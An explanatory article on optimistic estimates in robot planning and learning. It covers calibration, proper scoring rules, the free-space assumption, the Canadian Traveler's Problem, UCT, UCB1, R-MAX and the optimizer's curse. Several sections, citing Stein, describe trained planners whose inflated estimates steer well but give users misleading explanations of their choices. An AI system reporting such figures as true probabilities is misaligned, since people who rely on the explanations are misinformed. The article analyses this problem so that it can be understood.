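# Optimistic and biased estimates in planning: when numbers that improve behaviour mislead the people who read them

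## What does a number in a plan claim about the world?

A planner is a program that chooses actions by comparing their estimated costs or chances of success. Many planners have to act before all the relevant information is available. For instance, a robot may set off through a building it has no map of and fill the gaps with estimates. An optimistic estimate puts the chance of success too high or the cost too low. Planners sometimes choose better actions with optimistic estimates than with accurate ones. This is harmless while only the planner uses the numbers, but engineers also want robots that can explain their choices, and the explanations may consist of the same numbers.

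Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar university building has to reach a goal 100 metres to its left, out of sight. It can follow the hallway or go through a classroom door. Most people would follow the hallway, because a classroom is probably a dead end, but the robot enters the classroom. Asked why, it answers that it would have taken the hallway if it had estimated a 10% chance, instead of 90%, that the classroom led to the goal, and a 95% chance, instead of 75%, that the hallway did. The roboticist Gregory Stein built a simulated robot that produces explanations of this form, described in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (2021).

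The 90% figure steers the robot, since a lower figure would have sent it down the hallway. It also leads the person who asked to think that nine out of ten doors like this one open onto a way through. A number's stated meaning is the quantity named on its label, in this case "the chance that the classroom leads to the goal". A number can steer the robot well even when its stated meaning is false.

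### How the number steers

The 90% is a small extract from what is technically called a belief. A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, which the planner updates as observations come in. For a building, that would mean weighing every floor plan that fits what the robot has seen. Planning over all of them soon becomes impractical, because the tree of possible actions and results can grow exponentially with the number of steps ahead. Practical planners therefore work with a summary. Stein's planner keeps three figures for each unexplored region, including the chance of success.

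The planner uses that chance to work out an expected cost, the average cost of an action over its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Some invented distances make this concrete. Say the hallway certainly reaches the goal, in 130 metres. The classroom, if it has a way through, gets the robot there in 100. If it has none, the robot wastes 40 metres going in and out and then walks the hallway anyway. Write p for the chance that the classroom leads through. The expected cost of trying it first is then

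p × 100 + (1 − p) × (40 + 130) = 170 − 70p metres.

At p = 0.9 this comes to 107 metres, which is shorter than the hallway's 130, but at p = 0.1 it comes to 163. The two options break even at about p = 0.57, and the robot's choice depends only on whether p is above or below that threshold. It chooses the classroom door at ratings of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, and the hallway at 0.5 and 0.05.

If the true chance is 0.6 and the planner's estimate is 0.9, the robot does exactly what it would do if the planner knew the true chance, but a person who asks for an explanation gets a figure 30 points too high. If the true chance is 0.56 and the estimate is 0.58, the estimate is very nearly right, yet it sends the robot through the wrong door. That mistake adds less than a metre on average, because the options are almost equal there. An estimate on the wrong side of the threshold adds more distance when the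 true chance is far from the threshold. If the true chance is 0.1, an estimate of 0.9 adds 33 metres on average. Researchers call this average extra distance decision loss.

Stein calls the switching point the decision boundary and defines it as the point where two actions' expected costs are equal. In a real building, the boundary shifts with the distances and with the planner's estimates for every other unexplored region, so it has no fixed value like 0.57. Because it shifts, a long record of choices at different distances would help an observer narrow down the planner's estimates, whereas a single choice shows only which side of the boundary they fell on.

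### What a reader can rely on

People have thresholds too, and theirs may differ from the robot's. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by being caught in the rain without one. That person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%, so forecasts of 15% and 95% lead to the same choice, but the difference matters to someone deciding whether to hold a party outdoors. Similarly, reporting a true 0.6 as 0.9 does not worsen the robot's route, but it could badly mislead a building manager who will send a loaded trolley after the robot only if the chance of a way through is at least 80%.

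A reader whose purposes are unknown needs calibrated probabilities. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a probability of 70% happen. If p(x) is the prediction for case x, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, perfect calibration requires E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that the predictor outputs. Checking this takes a record of many cases, sorted by prediction. The record below uses invented figures for a robot that has rated 300 corridors.

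| Rated chance of leading through | Corridors | Led through | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 50% | 100 | 31 | 31% |
| 80% | 100 | 55 | 55% |

The ratings rank the corridors correctly, which makes them quite useful to a planner, but taken literally they are wrong in every row. A rating of 80% should be read as 55%.

Bias is a coarser measure than calibration. It is the gap between the average prediction and the average outcome. The ratings in the table average 50% and the frequencies about 33%, so the bias is about 17 points towards optimism. Estimates can have no bias and still be poorly calibrated. If 40 of 100 corridors rated 20% led through, and 60 of 100 rated 80% did, the average rating and the average frequency would both be 50%, but each rating would be off by 20 points.

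In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) sorted 85 rain forecasts by the probability the forecaster had given. It rained on about half of the occasions rated 80% or more and on 7% of those rated below 20%. Brier concluded that the forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones but should adjust his probability scale.

The case for calibration as the standard rests on a theorem. Gopalan and Hu prove that if a predictor is perfectly calibrated, no rule for turning its predictions into actions does better than taking them at face value, whatever the decision and payoffs. Conversely, a predictor that people can take at face value in every decision must be calibrated. An uncalibrated number may work perfectly for one decision, as 0.9 did for the robot with the 0.57 threshold, but there will be some other decision where another rule would do better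 than trusting it.

Calibrated ratings can still be unhelpful. A planner that rated all 300 corridors in the table at 33% would be perfectly calibrated over that record but useless for choosing between them. Calibration also holds only on average, so ratings could match frequencies over the whole building while being far too high for classrooms and too low for hallways. Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasters can give the same day a 60% and a 30% chance of rain without contradiction, since each figure is an average over a different group of days. Calibration therefore describes a predictor's record and does not show that any single forecast is the one true probability.

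### Scores that reward an honest report

How could anyone get a forecaster to state what it believes? Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau and worried about colleagues "playing the system", which meant choosing the forecast that would score well over the one they thought true. His remedy was a score that leaves nothing to play for. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Low scores are good. (Brier himself added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every value. Other scores run the opposite way, with high values good, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) warns that both conventions are in use.)

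Take a forecaster who believes that a corridor has a 0.6 chance of leading through. If it reports 0.6, the expected score is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.

If it reports 0.8 instead, the expected score is

0.6 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.024 + 0.256 = 0.28.

The exaggeration improves the score slightly when the corridor leads through and worsens it a lot when the corridor does not. A report that differs from the belief raises the expected penalty by the square of the difference, here 0.2² = 0.04, so 0.6 is the best report. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

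Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 for reporting 1. Under that rule, forecasters do best by claiming certainty about anything they think is more likely than not.

Engineers usually score a navigating robot by the distance it travels. In the classroom example, where the true chance is 0.6, a planner that uses an estimate of 0.6 and one that uses 0.9 both try the classroom and travel 128 metres on average. Their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.33, but an engineer who looks only at distance cannot tell them apart and has no reason to keep the estimate at 0.6.

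Allan Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes three ways a weather forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, quality is the match between the forecast and what happened, and value is the benefit that decision makers get from using it. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value, an example given by the World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research. The robot's 0.9 has good value for planning the route but poor quality as a description.

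Consistency is harder to apply to a machine. A human forecaster who believes 0.6 and announces 0.9 is misreporting their own judgement. A planner may contain no figure except the 0.9, in which case its report matches its internal estimate but is still wrong about the building.

### How the number comes to be wrong

Some wrong numbers are simply mistakes. A network misreads a photograph of a doorway, or a forecaster's numbers run too high, as in Brier's 85 forecasts. Nobody intended these errors, and correcting them should help both the planner and the reader.

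Other numbers are intentionally wrong. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research accepts that deliberately forecasting an event too often may be justified when missing it would have serious consequences, and gives fog at airports as the example. Robots use a similar bias, the free-space assumption, when they treat anything not yet seen to be blocked as open. Whoever chooses such a bias can record it and warn people about it.

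It can be hard for people who see only a forecast to tell whether a bias in it comes from a policy or a mistake. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of the channel's published rain probabilities for 42 places in the United States. Near-term figures between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% and above 90% were not. Overall, the forecasts overstated the chance of rain, most of all in the warm half of the year. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, traced the channel's performance to its forecasting policies and tools, and noted that it artificially avoided forecasts of 50%. A viewer with only the forecasts and a rain gauge might have attributed all of this to the difficulty of predicting weather.

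Training can also produce a bias that nobody chose. Engineers adjust a neural network until the planner that uses its estimates makes good choices, whether or not the estimates are accurate. If an estimate of 0.9 produces better routes than the true chance of 0.6, training will tend to push the estimate up. Nothing in the program records the inflation, and the figure is still labelled "chance of leading to the goal". Unlike fixing an ordinary mistake, correcting the figure may make the robot worse at its job.

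Stein acknowledged, among the limitations of his work, that his own system might have this problem. He wrote that good performance may require the robot to "cheat" by estimating artificially high likelihoods, so that it does not pass over a possible route to the goal. Accurate estimation and good performance would then conflict, and he warned that the system's estimates "may mislead the user if they differ from their implied interpretable meaning". His experiments measured how far simulated robots travelled, and he left trials with human users to future work.

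## Why can a robot do well by assuming that unseen routes are open?

The free-space assumption is about as optimistic as an estimate can be, because the planner gives every route a 100% chance of being open until the robot sees otherwise. For the classroom door in the last section, the planner sets p to 1, calculates an expected walk of 100 metres and sends the robot in. Engineers know that buildings have dead ends, but they have still used the rule on many robots.

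### Plan, move, look, plan again

Koenig and Smirnov (1997), in *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption*, describe the method as a popular way of reaching a goal in unknown terrain. On a map divided into cells, it runs as follows:

1. Treat every cell as open unless the robot has seen that it is blocked.
2. Find the shortest path to the goal on that map.
3. Follow the path and add whatever the sensors detect to the map.
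4. If an obstacle turns up on the path, go back to step 2 from the robot's current position.

The robot stops when it reaches the goal, or when even the optimistic map shows no path to it. D*, a planning program by the roboticist Anthony Stentz, works this way. *Analysis of Greedy Robot-Navigation Methods*, by Mudgal, Tovey and Koenig, recounts a demonstration in which D* guided an off-road vehicle over 1,410 metres of unfamiliar ground, mostly flat but scattered with slag heaps, trees, rocks and debris.

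The method takes little computation because it avoids the exponentially growing tree of possible actions and results. *Greedy On-Line Planning* (Koenig, 2002) classes the free-space rule as assumption-based planning, which picks one outcome for each uncertain action and plans as if that outcome were certain. The robot then has an ordinary shortest-path problem to solve on a single map, and nobody has to supply probabilities.

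The planner has to solve that problem again each time the robot finds an unexpected obstacle. On large terrains, a new search can take minutes while the robot stands idle, according to Koenig and Likhachev (2002) in "D* Lite". D* reuses the results of its earlier searches and is ten to a hundred times faster than searching from scratch. D* Lite, a simpler program with the same behaviour, stores the distance from each cell to the goal. When the robot finds an obstacle, most of these distances stay the same and many of the changes don't affect its path, so the program recalculates only the changed distances that matter for the new path.

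If a robot wrongly assumes that an unseen corridor is open, it goes there, sees the wall and corrects the map. Assuming that every unseen cell is blocked would take just as little computation, but it would keep the robot inside the area it had already mapped, so the robot might never find out that a corridor was open.

Each optimistic plan therefore either takes the robot to the goal or adds an obstacle to the map. The map has a finite number of cells, so the robot can add only a finite number of obstacles. Koenig concludes that the robot will get to any goal it can reach, provided that the terrain is safe to explore, with no stairwell it could fall down, for example. If no path remains on the optimistic map, none exists in the building, so the robot can stop searching. If the robot completes its first plan without meeting an obstacle, it has taken the shortest route, because every path open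 in the building was also open on the optimistic map.

### How far can optimism lead a robot astray?

None of this limits how far the robot has to walk. Mudgal, Tovey and Koenig begin their analysis of D* with an identity that makes the price of optimism visible. For a robot that reaches its goal,

distance travelled = length of the first plan + all later increases in the remaining distance.

Suppose the first plan is 10 km long. After 1 km the robot finds the way blocked and has to return to the start, then travel another 12 km. The remaining distance rises from 9 km to 13 km, and this 4 km increase makes the whole trip 14 km. The journey is never shorter than the first plan, and each obstacle adds any increase it causes in the remaining distance.

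An obstacle adds a lot to the robot's route only if the way around it is long. The proof shows that a map with a given number of cells can hold only a limited number of such obstacles, so few of the corrections can be large.

On a map of n cells, a robot that explores systematically and backs out of dead ends can find any reachable goal in a number of moves that is, at worst, proportional to n. Koenig, Smirnov and Tovey (2003) proved in *Performance Bounds for Planning in Unknown Terrain* that the free-space rule's worst case exceeds the best possible one by a factor that grows at least as fast as log n / log log n and no faster than the square root of n. Mudgal, Tovey and colleagues (2005) proved a much lower upper limit in *Bounds on the Travel Cost of a Mars Rover Prototype Search Heuristic*. They showed that the worst-case distance grows no faster than n log n on grids and no faster than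 n log² n on arbitrary networks.

When a grid grows a hundredfold, from 10,000 cells to a million, the robot's worst-case distance per cell could grow tenfold under the old upper limit but by at most half under the new one. The lower limit on that distance grows by about 30%, so little uncertainty remains about how fast the worst case grows on grids.

These bounds limit how badly the robot can do, but they leave out constant factors, so they do not give a distance for any particular building, and they describe the worst possible map. Koenig reports that travel distances in practice are short when obstacles are sparse, as one would expect, but also when the assumption does not hold. For users who need a stronger guarantee, Koenig and Smirnov offered Basic-VECA, a method whose worst case stays within a user-chosen constant factor of the best possible.

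An old map or a satellite photograph often gives a robot some idea of which routes are more likely to be open. Worst-case bounds do not take these likelihoods into account. The free-space rule ignores them too, so it may make the robot travel farther than necessary, even on ordinary maps.

### Roads under snow

The Canadian Traveler's Problem, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1991, makes this loss measurable. A driver has a complete road map and wants to reach a destination, but snow may have blocked some of the roads. The driver can see whether a road is open only from one of its two ends, and roads do not open or close during the trip. In the version relevant here, each road is blocked independently with a known probability, and the driver wants the plan with the shortest expected travel distance.

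In an invented example, two routes lead to a town. The short route is 10 km long but may be blocked somewhere, and the detour is 12 km long and certainly open. Under the free-space assumption, the driver estimates 10 km for the short route and takes it. If it is blocked, the driver returns to the start and takes the detour.

Suppose the 10 km route has a 0.3 probability of being blocked, and the driver would see the block after 1 km. The driver then covers 10 km with probability 0.7 and 1 + 1 + 12 = 14 km with probability 0.3, for an average of 11.2 km. This is shorter than the 12 km alternative, so the optimistic choice is right, although the stated 10 km is 1.2 km too low. If the probability of a block is instead 0.9 and the driver would see it only after 9 km, the trip is 10 km with probability 0.1 and 9 + 9 + 12 = 30 km with probability 0.9. The optimistic choice then averages 28 km,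 which is 16 km longer than the alternative.

If the short route is blocked with probability q, and the robot discovers any block after d km, it will travel 10 + q × (2 + 2d) km on average by trying that route first.

| Block would show after | Chance of a block | Optimistic estimate | Average cost of trying the short route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 30% | 10 km | 11.2 km | short route |
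| 1 km | 90% | 10 km | 13.6 km | detour |
| 9 km | 30% | 10 km | 16 km | detour |
| 9 km | 90% | 10 km | 28 km | detour |

The estimate is the same in every row, but whether optimism helps depends on when the driver discovers a block as well as how likely the block is. A 30% chance of snow does little harm if the driver finds out early, but much more if the driver finds out late. The break-even probability is 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of kilometres driven before the block shows. It is 50% for a block that shows after 1 km and 10% for one that shows after 9 km.

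With one short route, the extra distance is limited. But suppose there are ten such routes, each almost certain to be blocked after 9 km. The optimistic driver tries all ten, because 10 km always looks better than 12 km, and drives 10 × 18 + 12 = 192 km. Each further route adds another 18 km, while the best plan is still 12 km, so pure optimism can be arbitrarily worse.

### Four estimates for one journey

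The obvious remedy, computing the best plan from the probabilities, is feasible only for tiny maps, as Eyerich, Keller and Helmert (2010) explain in *High-Quality Policies for the Canadian Traveler’s Problem*. A planner has to consider what to do at each location for every combination of what is known about the roads, and each road can be known to be open, known to be blocked or unknown. With 20 locations and 49 roads, there are up to 20 × 3⁴⁹ cases, or about 5 × 10²⁴. Eyerich et al. knew of no exact method that could handle more than 15 uncertain roads.

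They therefore compared several ways of estimating the remaining cost. With each method, the driver picks the move with the lowest total of immediate travel cost and estimated remaining cost. They also drew a small map on which most of the methods go wrong. The best plan on this map reaches the goal through a junction at a cost of 90, while a guaranteed direct road costs 100.

The optimistic policy is the free-space rule. On the small map, it goes to the right junction and then makes a useless side trip towards a road that has a very low weight but is almost certainly blocked. The total weight of its route is 170.

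Hindsight optimisation uses the probabilities by drawing many random weathers that fit what the driver has seen, computing the shortest open route in each one and averaging the lengths. Its weakness is that each route assumes the driver knows the weather in advance. The small map has a place from which three roads lead on, and there is a 7/8 chance that at least one of them gives a short route. Going there would be a good choice for a driver who knew which road to take, but a real driver would have to guess. On arrival the method accounts for this and sends the driver back, which brings the total distance to 110.

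Optimistic rollout simulates a driver who doesn't know the weather in advance. For each random weather, it simulates one journey, called a rollout, in which the driver follows the free-space rule, wrong turns included. It then averages the distances. The method therefore overestimates the distance from places where the free-space rule would behave badly. On the small map, its simulated driver would make the useless side trip from the good junction, so the method avoids that junction and takes the direct road for 100.

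UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", also simulates journeys without foreknowledge, but it learns from one simulation to the next. With enough simulations it finds the plan that costs 90. Eyerich, Keller and Helmert prove that this holds on every map, and that the estimates fall in a fixed order when the number of simulations is very large:

optimistic ≤ hindsight ≤ UCT = true cost of the best plan ≤ optimistic rollout.

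The snow-road example with a 90% chance of a block after 9 km gives a different value for each.

| Estimate at the start | Value | A label under which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 10 km | distance if every unseen road is open |
| Hindsight | 11.8 km | average distance for a driver told the weather in advance |
| UCT, in the limit | 12 km | average distance under the best plan |
| Optimistic rollout | 28 km | average distance for a driver who follows the free-space rule |

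All four numbers are correct answers to some question about the trip, but a person who sees only "estimated distance: 10 km" will probably take it as an answer to the third question. The free-space figure is therefore misleading unless it is labelled as a free-space figure.

### Thirty road networks

Eyerich and colleagues tested the methods on 30 road networks, built by joining scattered points into a mesh of triangles. Ten networks had 20 locations, ten had 50 and ten had 100, and the number of roads ranged from 49 to 287. They randomly chose each road's length between 1 and 50 and its probability of being blocked between 0 and 1, and put the start and the goal at opposite ends. They ran each method 1,000 times on every network, with blockages that always left at least one route to the goal open. The simulation-based methods used 10,000 rollouts. They ran UCT in a blind version, which starts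 without information about where the goal is, and an optimistic version, which uses the free-space rule for guidance.

| Average travel cost | 20 locations | 50 locations | 100 locations | Seconds per decision, 100 locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic policy | 186.5 | 303.7 | 383.0 | 0.00 |
| Hindsight optimisation | 165.7 | 275.4 | 371.3 | 0.88 |
| Optimistic rollout | 162.2 | 259.5 | 331.5 | 7.71 |
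| Blind UCT | 185.9 | 392.1 | 564.9 | 7.38 |
| Optimistic UCT | 155.4 | 244.7 | 316.5 | 2.87 |

Optimistic UCT cut the average travel cost of the free-space rule by 17 to 19% at each network size. On individual networks, the reduction ranged from 5% to 32%. Optimistic rollout came second at every size, which is a little surprising because it plans as if the driver will keep making naive choices for the rest of the trip. Adding one step of sensible comparison to a naive rule evidently helps a lot.

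Using the probabilities did not always help. Hindsight optimisation did worse than the free-space rule on four of the ten largest networks. Blind UCT is proven to find the best plan eventually, but on the largest networks its routes were 47% longer than the free-space rule's. On one medium-sized network, its routes averaged 918, compared with 467 for the free-space rule and 366 for optimistic UCT. Its early simulations move at random until they reach the goal, and 10,000 simulations were far too few to make up for that.

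Part of the gap between optimism and the better methods comes from the design of the test. The average road had a 50% chance of being blocked, and the risks varied widely between roads, so there was a lot to gain from knowing them. Eyerich and colleagues also ran a second set of 120 networks, made by other researchers for a related problem, in which all roads on a map had the same probability of being blocked. At 10%, the free-space rule and optimistic UCT performed about the same, averaging 155.2 and 155.5. At 30% they averaged 216.9 and 211.4, and at 60% they averaged 302.4 and 281.6, so optimistic UCT was about 7% lower. The smaller differences make sense, since a driver cannot use probabilities that are the same everywhere to pick the safer road.

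The simulating methods also had the exact probabilities from which the weather was drawn. A robot in an unmapped building has nothing of the sort, and these experiments do not show how much of the advantage would survive if the probabilities were themselves poor guesses. The free-space rule cannot suffer from bad probabilities because it uses none. (A later section deals with planners that learn their probabilities from experience.)

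### Optimism as a starting point for search

The two versions of UCT make the most telling comparison in the study, because they run the same search and differ mainly in their use of optimistic estimates. At each decision point in a simulated journey, UCT picks the option i with the highest value of

B × √(log N / nᵢ) − tᵢ − Cᵢ.

N is the number of earlier simulations that reached this point by the same path, and nᵢ is how many of them then took option i. The travel cost of the option is tᵢ, and Cᵢ is the average cost from there to the goal in those simulations. The last two terms favour options with low costs so far. The square root is large for options that the search has seldom tried, so some simulations try those too. The next section discusses bonuses of this kind. B sets the balance between the square root and the costs. Eyerich and colleagues tied B to the average cost of the simulations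 so far and made it ten times smaller in the optimistic version, so that the search spent less effort on options that looked poor.

Blind UCT starts with no averages to go on. The optimistic version starts as if it had already run 20 simulations of each option, each with exactly the travel cost that the free-space rule predicts. Eyerich and colleagues call these invented simulations virtual rollouts. Results were similar for any number of them between 5 and 80, and much worse with 0 or 1. The optimistic version also tries the options with the lowest free-space estimates first.

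The free-space distance was therefore a very valuable first guess, even though it made a poor policy when the driver simply followed it. It ignores the chance that snow has blocked a road, but it still gives lower estimates to roads that lead towards the goal than to roads that lead away from it. Blind UCT can find this difference only by trial and error. When UCT starts from the free-space distance, its simulations then account for the roads that snow may have blocked.

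The return to the snow road shows how quickly they can do so. Take the 90% chance of a block after 9 km again. The short route begins with 20 virtual rollouts at 10 km each, and real simulations of it average 28 km. After k of them, the running average is

(20 × 10 + 28k) / (20 + k) km.

With typical results, the estimate passes 12 km at the third simulation, and the detour starts to look better. After 10,000 simulations the estimate would be 27.96 km, so the virtual rollouts would have almost no effect on it. This is why the proof that UCT eventually finds the best plan still holds when they are included.

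However, a search that works well moves on to better roads instead of spending 10,000 simulations on a bad one. If it has tried the short route five times when the driver has to decide, the running average is 13.6 km, which is high enough to reject the route but less than half the true figure. The estimate for the chosen route should be close to the truth because it rests on many simulations, but the estimates for rejected routes can remain far too low. An explanation like those Stein's robot gives compares the two estimates, so a person who asked why the driver had not taken the short route would be told that it was 1.6 km longer, when the real difference is 16 km.

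Eyerich and colleagues measured travel costs and running times, and had no reason to check whether the figures for rejected roads were accurate. The inflation would be easy to remove in their method, because the programmer knows which 20 of the 25 journeys never took place. Those can be left out, but an average over the remaining five would be rough.

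## How does overrating untried options help an agent learn?

An agent that faces the same choice many times, unlike the driver making one trip on the snowy roads, has another reason to overrate unfamiliar options. What it learns from one attempt can improve the next.

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two lifts and counts a trip as a success if the lift comes within a minute. Lift A has succeeded in 6 of 10 tries and lift B in 1 of 2. A robot that always takes the lift with the better record will take A and learn nothing more about B as long as A's record stays above 50%. Yet B may be the better lift, since even a lift that comes within a minute 80% of the time has a 36% chance of succeeding at most once in its first two tries. As with an unseen corridor, the robot would soon correct an overestimate by trying B, but an estimate that is too low can last indefinitely. Researchers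 call the habit of rating little-known options highly "optimism in the face of uncertainty".

### A bonus that shrinks with experience

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned this habit into a short formula, UCB1, which the UCT search from the last section applies to trees. The agent picks the option j with the highest value of

average reward of j + √(2 ln n / nⱼ).

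Here n is the number of tries so far, nⱼ is how many of them went to option j, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The square root is an exploration bonus. It shrinks as the agent tries the option and grows slowly while the agent neglects it. For the two lifts, n is 12, and the scores are

A: 0.6 + √(2 ln 12 / 10) = 0.6 + 0.70 = 1.30

B: 0.5 + √(2 ln 12 / 2) = 0.5 + 1.58 = 2.08.

The robot takes lift B. Suppose B then fails three times in a row.

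| Tries so far | Record of A | Score of A | Record of B | Score of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 of 10 | 1.30 | 1 of 2 | 2.08 | B |
| 13 | 6 of 10 | 1.32 | 1 of 3 | 1.64 | B |
| 14 | 6 of 10 | 1.33 | 1 of 4 | 1.40 | B |
| 15 | 6 of 10 | 1.34 | 1 of 5 | 1.24 | A |

After three failures the robot goes back to A, but B's bonus then starts to grow again and will soon lead the robot to retry B.

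All eight scores exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities of success. They are upper bounds on the success rates. For a given number of tries of an option, the chance that its true success rate lies above its score is at most 1/n⁴, or about 1 in 20,000 when n is 12. With so few tries the bounds are uninformative, since no success rate can exceed 1. After more tries, the scores can look like probabilities. If A has succeeded in 60 of 100 tries and B in 10 of 20, A's score is 0.91, which a user could easily take for a 91% chance that the lift will come on time. As with the virtual rollouts, the programmer can easily leave out the part that inflates the score and display only the 60%.

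Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's expected regret, the total reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of tries. Lai and Robbins had already shown that no method can beat logarithmic growth. If the lifts' true success rates are 60% and 50%, the bound allows about 1,100 lost successes in a million trips, whereas a robot that always used the worse lift would lose 100,000. Over 1,000 trips the bound is 553, which is uninformative because even that robot would lose only 100.

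An agent can also avoid neglecting options without inflating any estimate, by usually taking the option with the best average and sometimes picking one at random, less often over time. In simulations with two or ten options, Auer and colleagues found that this rule almost always did best when well tuned. Its performance fell off rapidly when it was not, and it wasted tries when there were many poor options, because its random picks tried them all equally often.

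Programmers also tune UCB1. In *Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classical Planning*, Asai and Wissow (2026) write the bonus with a multiplier that stands for the top of the reward range. They observe that people often ignore this meaning and set the multiplier to whatever works best. The score may then no longer be a valid upper bound. They also point out that the guarantee no longer holds when a planner applies UCB1 to estimated distances to a goal, which have no fixed maximum.

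### Treating the unknown as perfect

The robot has the same two lifts to choose from after every ride, but in many problems an action changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in *R-max* (2002), extends optimism to such problems. The agent keeps a model that lists the reward and the next state for every action in every state. At first these entries are invented, and each action earns the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where the agent keeps earning that reward forever. The agent works out the best plan in this model, follows it and records what happens. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks the entry as known, replaces the invented figures with the observed ones and plans again.

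Brafman and Tennenholtz call the model "fictitious", and their proof depends on its errors being overestimates. If the best plan in the model stays among known entries, its estimated value is about right. The model may overrate the other plans but doesn't underrate them, so this plan must be close to the best in reality. If the plan is likely to run into unknown entries, the agent will learn something. This can happen only a limited number of times, because there are finitely many entries to learn.

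The theorem states that, with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes, R-MAX comes within a chosen margin of the best average reward achievable by any policy that settles down within a given number of steps. The time this takes is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the numbers of states, actions and steps and of the precision required, but it can still be very long. Under the paper's formula, for a problem with 10 states, policies that settle within 10 steps, rewards up to 1 and a margin setting of 0.1, the agent must try an action in a state 64 billion times before it may mark that entry as known. The theorem is better read as a proof that optimism works in principle than as an estimate of how long a robot would take to learn.

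### When there is no next time

The lift robot accepts some bad trips now for better ones later, so whether trying an untested lift is worthwhile depends on how many trips are left. Suppose lift A is known to succeed 60% of the time, while lift B has a 0.3 probability of being a 90% lift and a 0.7 probability of being a 30% lift. On average B succeeds 48% of the time, so each trial of B loses 0.12 successes. If five trials are enough to find out which kind of lift B is, they lose 0.6 successes in total. Each later trip then gains 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 successes on average, because the robot will switch to B if B turns out to be good. These gains make up for the trials after seven later trips. On the robot's last trip, trying B loses 0.12 successes on average and gains nothing, but UCB1 still adds the bonus because its formula has no term for the number of trips left.

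A robot that crosses an unfamiliar building once, like the one in Stein's classroom example, is close to this last-trip case. But it can still use what it learns in one building to choose better in the next. *Data-Efficient Policy Selection for Navigation in Partial Maps via Subgoal-Based Abstraction* (Paudel and Stein, 2023) studies a robot that does this. The robot has several navigation policies, each trained in a different kind of environment, and must discover which one suits the buildings it now works in. A UCB-style rule subtracts a bonus from each policy's average travel cost, so that little-tried policies look better. Every trial is a whole journey, however, and the robot may have to make several bad ones before it can rule a policy out.

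Paudel and Stein's robot therefore replays each finished journey in simulation to see how the other policies would have fared on the map it recorded. Where a replayed policy enters space the robot never saw, the program assumes a favourable outcome, so the replay gives the lowest cost that policy could have had. Both this figure and the UCB figure are optimistic, and the robot uses the higher of the two to remove optimism that the evidence already contradicts. In simulated mazes and offices, this cut total regret by 67 to 96% compared with the ordinary UCB rule.

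Irreversible harm is a more serious problem for the argument, since an agent cannot use what it learns from an accident if it can't recover. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a starting state in which one action is right and any other leads to a state of very low value. A learner with no prior knowledge cannot tell which action is right without trying them. Their theorem accounts for this by measuring a policy from its worst starting state. If a robot can fall down a stairwell and earn no reward from then on, the theorem guarantees it almost no reward. They say that their results are mainly interesting where every state can be reached from every other.

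### Optimism that nobody chose

An exploration bonus raises estimates deliberately. Even without one, the estimate for the chosen option can be too high, because the agent picks whichever of several uncertain options looks best.

Suppose that three routes save no distance, and that a planner's estimate of each saving is right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the planner picks the route with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 8.5 metres, because the planner has selected the highest of three errors. With ten such routes, it would average 15.4 metres. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that people who choose by such estimates should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased.

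Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the one for the option that is truly best. The estimate for the best option is right on average, so the highest estimate must average at least the best option's true value, and the chosen option cannot be worth more than that.

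The effect weakens when the options really differ, because the best one then tends to have the highest estimate. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 standard deviations to 0.54, and at three standard deviations apart it is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced the figures in their *Correction to* the article. Shared errors also weaken the effect. If a camera makes every corridor look 10 metres shorter than it is, all the estimates are wrong, but picking the shortest adds no further bias.

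The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) argues that the problem is in the estimated value, and that the decision may still be perfectly good. This is true of the three routes, but when some estimates are noisier than others, the decision can also be worse. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of coins. One had a reliable label of 50. The other nine held 45 coins each, but random errors made their labels range from 36 to 60. Someone choosing by the labels would take the box marked 60 and get 45 coins rather than 50.

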